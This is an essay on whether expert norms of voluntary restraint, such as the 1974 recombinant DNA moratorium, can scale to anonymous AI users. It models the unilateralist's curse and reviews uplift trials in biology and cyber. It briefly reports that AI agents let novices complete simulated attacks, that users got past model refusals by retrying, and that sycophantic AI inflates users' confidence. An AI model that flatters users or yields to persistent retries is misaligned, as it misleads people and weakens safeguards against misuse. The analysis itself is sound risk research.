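# Can Expert Norms of Voluntary Restraint Scale to Millions of AI Users?

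## What is a deference norm, and who are the newly capable?

Small professional communities have sometimes held back from risky work that no law prohibited. Molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, influenza researchers paused work on bird flu in 2012, and security researchers routinely keep software flaws private until a fix exists. Artificial intelligence now lets people outside these communities do some work that used to require years of training. There may be millions of these people, and most are anonymous. Whether the same restraint can spread to them depends a good deal on why the experts held back.

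*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat as a possible example of the problem. In 1939 Rotblat noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it took to start the process, so a chain reaction, and a bomb, might be possible. He assumed that other scientists were running similar experiments, and he decided to tell no one. After the war began, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic programme.

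Someone might ask an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, to review a free program that thousands of companies run, and the agent might find a serious flaw. Posting the flaw online might push the maintainers to fix it, but it might also help thieves exploit it. This person faces roughly the same choice as Rotblat, whether to speak or wait. But they are known only by a username, so they don't risk their reputation, their colleagues and their place in a field as Rotblat did.

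A norm is a shared expectation about how people in a group should behave, enforced through approval and disapproval rather than by courts. A *deference norm* is a shared expectation that a person able to act alone will hold back when the relevant group has not agreed to the act. A *voluntary moratorium* is narrower, because it is an agreement to pause a particular kind of work from a particular date, without any law requiring the pause. A deference norm applies at all times and can cover cases that nobody has listed.

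Rotblat first kept silent and then spoke, both on his own judgment and without any agreement with others, so his silence was strictly neither of these. He later left the American bomb project believing he had overestimated the German threat. A deference norm would have given him a reason to stay silent even after his own estimate changed.

Bostrom and colleagues define a *unilateralist situation* as one in which any member of a group can bring about an outcome that affects everyone, whatever the others want. They include the reverse case, in which any member can spoil something the rest are trying to do. When many well-meaning people in that position each judge alone, the most optimistic person decides the outcome, and harmful acts happen too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

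### Deferring in action and deferring in belief

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this, which differ in how much people have to know about one another.

The most obvious approach is for the people who could each act to share their data and reasoning, which may resolve their disagreement. To do that, they have to know who the others are, be able to reach them, and trust them with the information. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. Rotblat could hardly have asked the world's physicists whether to reveal the chain reaction without revealing it. And people who have all the same facts can still disagree about what to do.

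Each person can also adjust their own estimate. The idea comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize, so a sensible bidder offers less than their own estimate. Similarly, someone about to act alone can ask whether the action would still be worth taking if everyone else who could have taken it had considered it and declined. This requires no communication, but the person needs a rough idea of how many others there are, how far their judgments tend to err, and whether they are making the same correction.

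In one worked example by Bostrom and colleagues, a person who alone can act should do so whenever they estimate the action's value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of each person's error when two people can act, and to 1 when four can. They concede that real people will rarely manage the full calculation. It is even harder for an anonymous AI user, who has little way of knowing whether ten or ten thousand other people have made the same discovery.

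The remaining option is what Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A person keeps their own opinion but lets the group or an institution decide whether anyone acts on it. A biologist who thinks a moratorium is foolish can comply with it and still argue against it. Adjusting one's estimate is more demanding, because the biologist must become less sure that the moratorium is foolish.

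Moral deference comes in several versions, and even an arbitrary one would work if everyone kept it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. Their serious candidates are these:

- Follow existing laws or customs, where general obedience to them would remove the bias. A person has to know that the rule exists and that it covers the case.
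- Hold a vote among those able to act, and abide by it. The voters have to find one another and communicate.
- Where no vote is possible, imagine one, and act only if a majority would probably approve. This takes no contact at all, but it does take a fair guess at what strangers think, and enough self-awareness to notice that one is unusually optimistic.

The first of these looks the easiest to transfer to anonymous users, because it requires them to know a rule but almost nothing about one another. But people who know a rule may not keep it, and small professional circles may have had help that a rule on a web page lacks. Three supports seem worth testing against the historical record. One is *shared membership*, where people keep a norm because it belongs to a profession or laboratory they consider their own. Another is *reputation*, which works when others can recognise a person later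 and treat them accordingly. The third is *peer contact*, meaning direct conversation with others who could also act. An anonymous user may have none of these supports. Experts have usually had all three at once, so it is hard to tell which ones led them to keep their norms.

### How far AI widens the set of capable people

Many hundreds of millions of people now use AI chatbots every week. Very few of them want to do anything dangerous, and access to a chatbot does not by itself give anyone a virologist's skills. Who counts as newly capable depends on how much the tool adds to what a person could already do. Researchers call this "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. They usually measure it by comparing people who have AI with similar people who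 have only the internet. On present evidence, AI has clearly widened the set of capable people in software security, but the results in biology are more mixed.

AI helps novices in biology a great deal as long as the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts had taken, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices missed much of the help the models could give. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a growing number of people have enough rare knowledge to attempt serious misuse.

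The effect shrinks when people do physical laboratory work, which takes more than knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Nobody taught them the techniques. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a negligible difference.

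There were weaker signs that AI helped. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled estimate made after the fact put their success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of people without AI, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial cannot rule out slight harm, no effect, or a doubling of success. A ten-person pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also found no significant difference.

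In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that bad advice from the models partly explained this null result. The result therefore doesn't show that hands-on skill is a barrier no chatbot can lower. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting a key planning step right, but the reexamination found that only 29 had started lab work with a plan that could work. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Newer models no longer make several of the 2025 models' mistakes, so the old result is a poor guide to what novices can do now, although nobody has yet shown that a rerun with newer models would come out differently.

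The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had already taken a stronger view in December 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The report also drew on internal studies in which novices with a model could "succeed at hard wet lab tasks", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is in tension with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which about as many novices succeeded without AI as with it. The findings do not strictly conflict, because some novices with AI did succeed in that trial.

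In a fourth study, the Amazon-led *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. One group used only the internet, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Expert graders did not know which plans had involved AI. The study found material uplift in the radiological field and none in biology. Amazon then changed the model, and on retesting it no longer met the threshold for material uplift. To meet that threshold, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans, so a small effect in biology could have fallen short of it.

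An organiser of one of these trials warns in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether the trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

In security, events almost immediately overtook a randomised trial of whether AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at the research organisation RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants tried three simulated attacks of increasing difficulty, and half of the participants had AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained people, but the differences were mostly not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks,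 with or without AI.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to AI agents that anyone could use in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The user typed plain requests that showed no knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process hung. Months earlier, a technically trained person with a chatbot and eight hours could seldom get that result. The targets had no active defenders, so the challenges were considerably easier than breaking into a guarded company. Still, the user's skill no longer matters much once the agent does the whole job.

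Skill may matter for longer on difficult work. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) describes a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams showed the biggest gains, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. AI use was not randomly assigned, so stronger teams may simply have made better use of it. If the pattern is real, though, the first newly capable people will often be partly trained people such as students, hobbyists and programmers from neighbouring fields. They know enough to direct an agent but have never belonged to the group that follows the norm.

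The developers of the best models also cannot watch over all of this use, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on security tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Within about half a year, unsupervised models will probably be able to do whatever supervised models can do in this field today.

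### Well-meaning, careless, uninformed and malicious users

The trials measure what people can do but not what they would choose to do, which is what matters for a norm.

*Well-meaning* users have thought about the act and believe it does good. Bostrom and colleagues are concerned with these users, who can do great damage. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it in 1979, arguing that breaking nuclear secrecy was worth the help it might give other countries. Such people need a reason to hold back even when they are confident they are right, and moral deference is meant to supply one.

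*Careless* users could see the risk if they stopped to look, but they don't. Thomas Austin, the grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, falls somewhere between careless and well-meaning; he reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Argument may have little effect on careless users. A prompt at the right moment, or the prospect of embarrassment afterwards, could do more to restrain them.

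*Uninformed* users do not know that the act is dangerous or that others have agreed to wait. AI probably creates more of them, because an agent can give its user a result the user does not understand. Nearly all the methods Bostrom and colleagues propose require people to recognise that they are in a unilateralist situation, so a norm for uninformed users has to begin with telling them that they are in one.

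*Malicious* users want to cause harm, and a deference norm does not restrain them. Bostrom and colleagues restrict their principle to people acting for the common good. Stopping malicious users depends on law, better defences and safeguards in the models. So far, those safeguards slow people down more than they stop them. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. A norm among everyone else still helps a little, because when someone finds a flaw and keeps it quiet, malicious users have to find it unaided.

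## How many people must keep a norm when one breach is enough?

Even without malicious users, a large group of well-meaning people would probably still do some harmful things. Bostrom and colleagues show this with a short calculation, which we can also use to estimate roughly how many people would have to keep a norm.

Suppose N people could each carry out the same act. The act has a true value V, counting everyone it affects, and V is negative if the act does more harm than good. Nobody knows V, so each person estimates it and acts if their estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus an independent random error.

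Now let p be the chance that one person wrongly approves of a harmful act. That person holds back with probability 1 − p, and all N people hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that somebody acts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so V is measured in units of a typical individual error. If V = −1, a person approves only when their error is above +1, so p is about 0.159. One person alone would probably get this right. With four people, the formula gives a 49.9% chance that somebody acts.

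An act with V = −3 is much easier to recognise as harmful, and p falls to about 0.00135, or one person in 740. In a group of 150, roughly the size of a small research field, the risk that somebody acts is about 18%. In a group of a million, about 1,350 people would wrongly approve, and somebody is practically certain to act. The risk in the larger group would fall to 18% only if the act were far worse, with V at about −5.1.

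Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that the risk rises towards 1 as the group grows, with one exception. If there is a limit to how far anyone can misjudge an act, and the act is so bad that even the largest misjudgement would not make it look good, nobody approves of it, however large the group is. Some acts may be like that for well-meaning people, but the acts that need a norm are those on which sensible people can disagree.

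The same independence of errors tends to keep the average of many estimates close to the truth. But the highest estimate gets further above the truth as the group grows, and when one breach is enough, the highest estimate decides what happens.

### Adding a compliance rate

The published model has no norm-followers in it, but adding them is a simple extension. Let c be the compliance rate, the share of people who follow the norm whatever their own judgment. Only (1 − c)N people then judge for themselves, and the risk becomes:

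1 − (1 − p)^((1 − c)N)

For an act with V = −3, about 78 people can judge for themselves while the risk stays at 10%, whatever the size of the group. Staying within that limit requires about 48% of a group of 150 to follow the norm, and 99.992% of a group of a million.

| People able to act | Risk with no norm | Compliance for a 10% risk | Compliance for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 18% | 48% | 95.3% |
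| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.93% |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 99.992% | 99.9993% |

If 999 in every 1,000 members of the larger group kept the norm, there would still be a 74% chance that somebody broke it. All of these figures are for a single decision. A community that faces ten separate decisions, each with a 10% risk of a breach, has a 65% chance of at least one breach.

Milder harms are harder to prevent, though they do less damage. With V = −1, a single person who judges alone creates a 16% risk, so the risk stays under 10% only if everyone complies.

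Nobody can measure V for a real act, so the percentages are only illustrative. They are also sensitive to the shape of the bell curve's tails. With somewhat fatter tails (a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), p at V = −3 is more than four times as high, and the figure of 78 people falls to about 18. But under any of these assumptions, the number of independent judges a group can tolerate does not grow with the size of the group.

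### Can people correct for the curse themselves?

People who don't follow a norm could still be more careful by using the cautious threshold of Bostrom and colleagues (0.54 for two people, about 1 for four), which allows for the chance that everyone else has declined to act.

To calculate this threshold, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the values of possible acts themselves follow a bell curve centred on zero, and they look for the level that gives the group the best average result. That level is close to the amount by which the most optimistic of N people would, on average, overestimate an act's value. Extending the calculation to larger groups gives a threshold of about 2.6 for 150 people and 4.9 for a million.

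A wrong guess at N, the number of people who could act, can undo the correction. Someone who believes N is ten should use a threshold of about 1.5, but if N is actually ten thousand, the right threshold is about 3.8. If all ten thousand people use the lower threshold, at least one will almost certainly go ahead with an act whose value is −1.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, is more hopeful, pointing out that the risk approaches certainty only if people act naively on their own impressions. In its example, scientists decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each scientist's private impression is right 75% of the time. If 15 scientists follow their impressions, a harmful paper is published 98.7% of the time. If each also considers what it would imply if no one else published, the best strategy is to act on a favourable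 impression only about 15% of the time, at random. By the post's formulas, the risk then falls to about 43% and stays near that level however many scientists there are.

This shows that large groups are not bound to fail, but the result is still poor, because a majority vote among the same 15 people would release the harmful paper less than 2% of the time. The odds each person uses when randomizing must also be set according to N.

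People do not seem to reason this way by themselves. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Participants often went ahead when an act looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which reduced this excess of action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Both conditions are often met in an expert community, but neither holds for a user who is one of a million and may not know the stakes.

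### Are norm-breakers more optimistic than average?

The required compliance rates are probably too low because they treat people who ignore the norm as a random sample of the group. Someone who thinks an act is harmful has no reason to break a norm against it, so norm-breakers will tend to be people who favor the act. If their estimates are one standard deviation too high on average, then at V = −3, p rises from 0.00135 to about 0.023, and the group can tolerate only four norm-breakers instead of 78. The required compliance rate rises to 97% in a group of 150 and 99.9996% in a group of a million.

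In the worst case, the people who ignore the norm are exactly those who would have acted without it, so the norm prevents nothing. It would still look like a success, because nearly everyone may hold back anyway. At V = −3, about 99.87% of people do so with no norm, because they think the act is a bad idea. In the historical cases, a field in which nearly everyone held back may therefore have had a strong norm, or its members may just have agreed about the danger. People who disagreed about the danger and still held back are stronger evidence of a norm.

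The pool of people able to act can be biased too. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people never acquire a capability because they already think using it would be wrong, which leaves enthusiasts over-represented among those who have it. AI may weaken this effect, since people no longer have to train for years in something they have doubts about. But newcomers probably make bigger errors than specialists. If their errors are one and a half times as large, p at V = −3 is about 0.023, the same as if they were all optimists.

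AI advice may also make people somewhat more optimistic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people considered conflicts with others. Those who got flattering responses from an AI model judged their own behaviour more favourably than those who got responses without flattery, by about two points on a seven-point scale in imagined conflicts and one point in real ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a task in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. When the AI chose examples to fit a person's current guess, the person was less likely to find the rule and became more confident.

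Neither study involved dangerous technical work, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Its direction is still worrying, because an assistant that agrees with everyone makes cautious people more cautious and keen people keener. Even if the average opinion doesn't move, opinions spread further apart, and in a unilateralist situation a wider spread makes a breach more likely.

### What if everyone asks the same AI?

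The independence assumption becomes doubtful when many people consult a few similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may have grown since the study.

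If two people are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one is wrong in 32% of cases, both are wrong in 4%, and neither is wrong in 64%. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) explains, for teams of AI agents, that shared errors make it less likely that exactly one is wrong, and raise the chances of both being wrong and neither being wrong by equal amounts. Where a single error is fatal, shared errors therefore help, because the only good outcome is that neither is wrong.

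*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) gives a formula for this that covers the case where one approval is enough. It splits each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and a part unique to that judge. In votes by 28 models, the correlation was about 0.6 between models from different families and close to 1 between repeated answers from the same model.

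If users' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the formula would put the risk for an act with V = −3 at about 5% for 150 people, down from 18%, and about 54% for a million people, down from near certainty. The group could tolerate roughly 600 people acting on their own judgment instead of 78. In a group of a million, 99.94% would still have to comply, so the correlation lowers the required compliance rate only slightly.

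The average number of people who wrongly approve is still 1,350 in a million, but now nobody approves in almost half of cases, and in the rest about 2,500 people approve at once. If everyone shared the same error, the risk that anyone approves would fall to 0.135%, the same as for one person, but whenever one person acted, all million would. Rarer but larger breaches are preferable for a secret that one person can reveal, because the second leak hardly matters. They are less desirable if defenders could have coped with one reckless user at a time.

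Counting effective independent votes gives the wrong answer to this question. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent judges nine AI models are worth when they vote on language questions. The formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, likewise found that 32 models gave only about two effective votes.

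Effective votes measure how well a group's errors cancel out in an average or a majority, not how far its most extreme member strays. As long as each user's error has any private part, each of a million users is another chance for a breach. So even if a million users of such models amount to two or three effective votes, we can't calculate the risk as if they were two or three people, which would put it below half a percent at V = −3.

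It is also unclear how much people adopt the errors of the models they use. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading models of the time had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. On 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and skilled forecasters are among the people least likely to copy a chatbot. Someone who lets an agent do the whole job may adopt far more of its errors.

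### When harm adds up

Everything so far assumes that one breach does all the damage, but many harms build up gradually. One spam message is a nuisance, and the total damage depends on how many people send how much. If 95% of would-be spammers hold back, and the others send no more than average, 95% of the damage goes away. The same compliance would be almost useless against a harm that takes only one breach. In a group of a million at V = −3, it would leave 50,000 people judging for themselves, and about 67 of them would go ahead.

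Bostrom and colleagues add that the unilateralist's curse is milder for acts that people can undo. A mistake that others can find and reverse in time is more like spam, since each instance takes some effort to deal with but does not make the outcome permanent.

Software flaws have features of both kinds of harm. The first person to publish a flaw does most of the damage, but there are many flaws, and each one kept private until there is a fix is a separate gain. For each flaw, the relevant N is the number of people who have found it, which may be much smaller than the number who could look for it.

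Suppose four people know about each of 1,000 flaws, and publishing any one flaw has a value of −1. With no norm, about 500 flaws become public. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the norm, regardless of their own opinion, about 31 become public. An imperfect norm can therefore work very well as long as few people know about each flaw. If 100 people know about each one, about 550 become public at the same 95% compliance.

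## Why did biologists keep the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974?

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows the whole field did so for seven months. The Asilomar conference in California in February 1975 ended the pause and replaced it with safety rules, though people often date the pause to the conference itself. The timing helps explain why biologists complied, because some of the pressures that could have made them do so, such as grant conditions and the threat of lawsuits, arrived only at the conference or after it.

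### From one experiment to a set of rules

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island. Her teacher there, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer genes from person to person and telephoned Berg to object.

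Berg told him to get lost, according to the zoologist Matthew Cobb in the Distillations podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025). Berg then asked friends, colleagues and lawyers what they thought, could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk, and stopped it in December 1971. He later said he would have accepted the risk for himself, but doubted he had the right to accept it for the people around him.

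Hardly anyone else could have done the work at that point, because the first method needed six enzymes, and Mertz recalls that probably no other laboratory had them all at once. She reduced the number to two. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) introduced an even simpler method, which used one enzyme and a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy. Berg said the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", as quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

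Boyer described the method in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The scientists there voted overwhelmingly to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the hazards, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met in April 1974.

The committee's own letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

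- Making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that they did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature.
- Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

The 1974 letter asked scientists to halt only some recombinant DNA work, though people often describe the moratorium as a halt to all of it. For experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, the letter asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. It conceded that the concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and it called for an international meeting early the next year. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to one in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

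About 140 scientists from some 16 countries came to Asilomar, along with a few lawyers and 16 reporters. The organisers' proposals sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each higher level, and deferred some experiments altogether. The organisers expected to lose a vote and had planned not to hold one, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to see what the episode might teach people preparing for risks from AI. When one of the organisers asked for a show of hands after all, no more than five or six people opposed any part of the proposals.

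Within about a day, an advisory committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency that paid for most of this research, adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. Full guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, the middle of which required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

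### How well did the scientists know one another?

There is no good count of the laboratories that could have done the deferred experiments in 1974. The closest substitute is the conference's invitation list, which had between 150 and 200 names. The list gives only a rough idea of scale, because some invitees did not splice genes and some people who did may not have been invited.

Cobb thinks the letter's signers could call on everybody to stop because "basically they knew everybody". For example, Maxine Singer, who co-wrote the Gordon Conference letter, was a close friend of Berg's. Boyer had sent an enzyme to Berg's laboratory, and Cohen worked at Berg's university. But these ties did not give anyone control over what the others did. One of Berg's students joined Cohen and Boyer in cloning frog DNA without telling him.

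Cohen also had a plasmid, pSC101, that other laboratories needed. In a 1977 documentary he said that it had been the only one known to work for these experiments, and that colleagues had begun writing to ask for it before he published. In recordings from Asilomar, Berg described daily telephone calls from people who wanted the plasmid. He said that when he asked what it was for, callers sometimes described "some kind of a horror experiment" that they had not thought through.

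Forty years later, Berg told Grace that all the necessary reagents had been commercially available and that nobody needed special materials. That may be true of the enzymes, or of a slightly later date, but the statements from the 1970s are probably more reliable about the plasmid. A newcomer who wanted it would have had to ask one of the letter's future signatories, or someone who had already got it from them. Even if the request was granted, a worried colleague would have learned who was planning which experiment.

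Journals and funders had power over these scientists too, but there is little sign that they used it during the voluntary phase. Three leading journals printed the letter, and Grace credits journals with helping to organise the pause but does not say they enforced it by refusing papers. NIH did not yet have a rule tying grants to compliance. The need to publish probably restrained people indirectly, because biologists get credit for an experiment by publishing how they did it. Anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal the violation or give up the credit.

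### Did anyone break the rules?

Berg wrote in 2004 that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* uses the same words. The physician Robert Cook-Deegan wrote more cautiously in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, that there are no known violations of the voluntary phase. It is hard to claim more, because nobody was inspecting laboratories.

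The lack of reported breaches is stronger evidence that biologists kept the moratorium if a breach would easily have come to light. The later NIH guidelines offer a rough test of this, because people did break them.

In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but the NIH director had not yet certified it for use. News of the approval reached UCSF by telephone and spread by word of mouth. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months, apparently thought the approval meant he could use the plasmid. He used it to clone the rat insulin gene, and Peter Seeburg, another postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, used it to clone the rat growth hormone gene.

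Cook-Deegan gives two dates for when the insulin team learned of the mistake, 4 February and 1 March. If the earlier date is right, the work continued for several weeks after Ullrich knew. William Rutter, the head of the laboratory, discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then cloned the gene again in another plasmid, which NIH had certified in April. When Rutter and a colleague announced the result at a press conference in May, they did not mention the first attempt.

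The breach became public on 30 September, when Nicholas Wade reported it in *Science*. Soon afterwards, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists in the field were questioning how the group had worked so fast under such strict rules, when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer. The Senate held a hearing, and UCSF and NIH investigated but took no further action. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case cast doubt on those investigations' findings, and the university appealed. The experiments had posed no real danger. NIH certified pBR322 in July 1977, and it proved safer than the alternatives.

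A second suspected breach involved Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had helped write the guidelines but called the dangers "imaginary". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, learned through a freedom of information request that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. NIH froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated. No one in his laboratory said he had broken the safety rules, and the investigators cleared him.

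The only known deliberate violation came in 1980, when Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. His university's review board was still considering his proposal, and he had told the patients and his hosts in Israel that he would not use recombinant DNA. Rumours spread among blood researchers and reached an NIH scientist, whose colleague telephoned Cline. Cline denied the rumours, but the *Los Angeles Times* published the story that October. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to new funding proposals. Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to his reputation was the heaviest penalty, because most molecular biologists still recognised his name more than fifteen years later.

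Gossip, a reporter and an outside campaign group brought these cases to light, and routine checks played little part. The UCSF breach stayed out of the press for over six months even though several people at the university and a senior NIH official knew something about it. The voluntary moratorium lasted only about seven months, so a breach in 1974 could easily have stayed secret until the moratorium ended. However, historians have since studied the period closely, and lawyers in the patent case found new documents about UCSF's work. A breach by one of the leading laboratories would probably have surfaced by now, though one by an obscure laboratory might not have.

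### Why did people hold back?

Many biologists doubted the danger, so agreement about it cannot fully explain why they kept the moratorium. Watson signed the letter, changed his mind and called himself a "jackass" for signing. At the conference he argued for lifting the moratorium with or without guidelines. He later recalled being depressed because he could not tell when his own experiments would start. Yet nobody has accused him of starting early. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this pattern of complying in action while defying in thought.

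*Conscience* clearly started the process. Berg gave up his experiment in 1971, before any letter, bill or grant rule required it. David Baltimore, another signatory, set aside work on polio that used the new technique. But people relying on conscience tend to make exceptions for themselves. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed scientists thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have rationalised his concerns away if they had affected his own work. If each scientist had decided alone which experiments were dangerous, quite a few would probably have exempted their own. The letter made that harder because its list covered types of experiment, such as those with tumour virus DNA, regardless of who was doing them.

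Grace favours *peer pressure* as the explanation, concluding that informal social mechanisms played an "overwhelming part" in producing the pause. Her study relies partly on interviews with Berg and Baltimore, who helped organise both the moratorium and the Asilomar conference and so have some interest in portraying the community as responsible. MIRI also noted that nobody had separately vetted the study's conclusions. But two unhappy participants also described this pressure. Cohen recalled that people at Asilomar who disagreed "were afraid to say so", and Boyer remembered accusations and shouting. They were talking about the conference, not the months before it, and their memories may be biased too. Still, organisers and critics had opposite reasons for telling the story, so their agreement that the pressure was strong is some evidence that it was.

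*Fear of legislation* explains the later guidelines better than it explains the original pause. When Berg's committee met in April 1974, the public knew almost nothing about recombinant DNA. *The New York Times* ran its first article on the technique that May. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months after Asilomar, according to *Time*. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law. At most, scientists may have worried about future legislation, since an article in *Science* had warned that a loss of public trust could lead to limits on research.

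The threat of lawsuits came later still, on the last night of the conference, when lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable if an experiment hurt someone. Berg said the talks "put the fear of God into the audience". They may well have helped the guidelines to pass the next morning, but they cannot explain why biologists had held off on the experiments since July.

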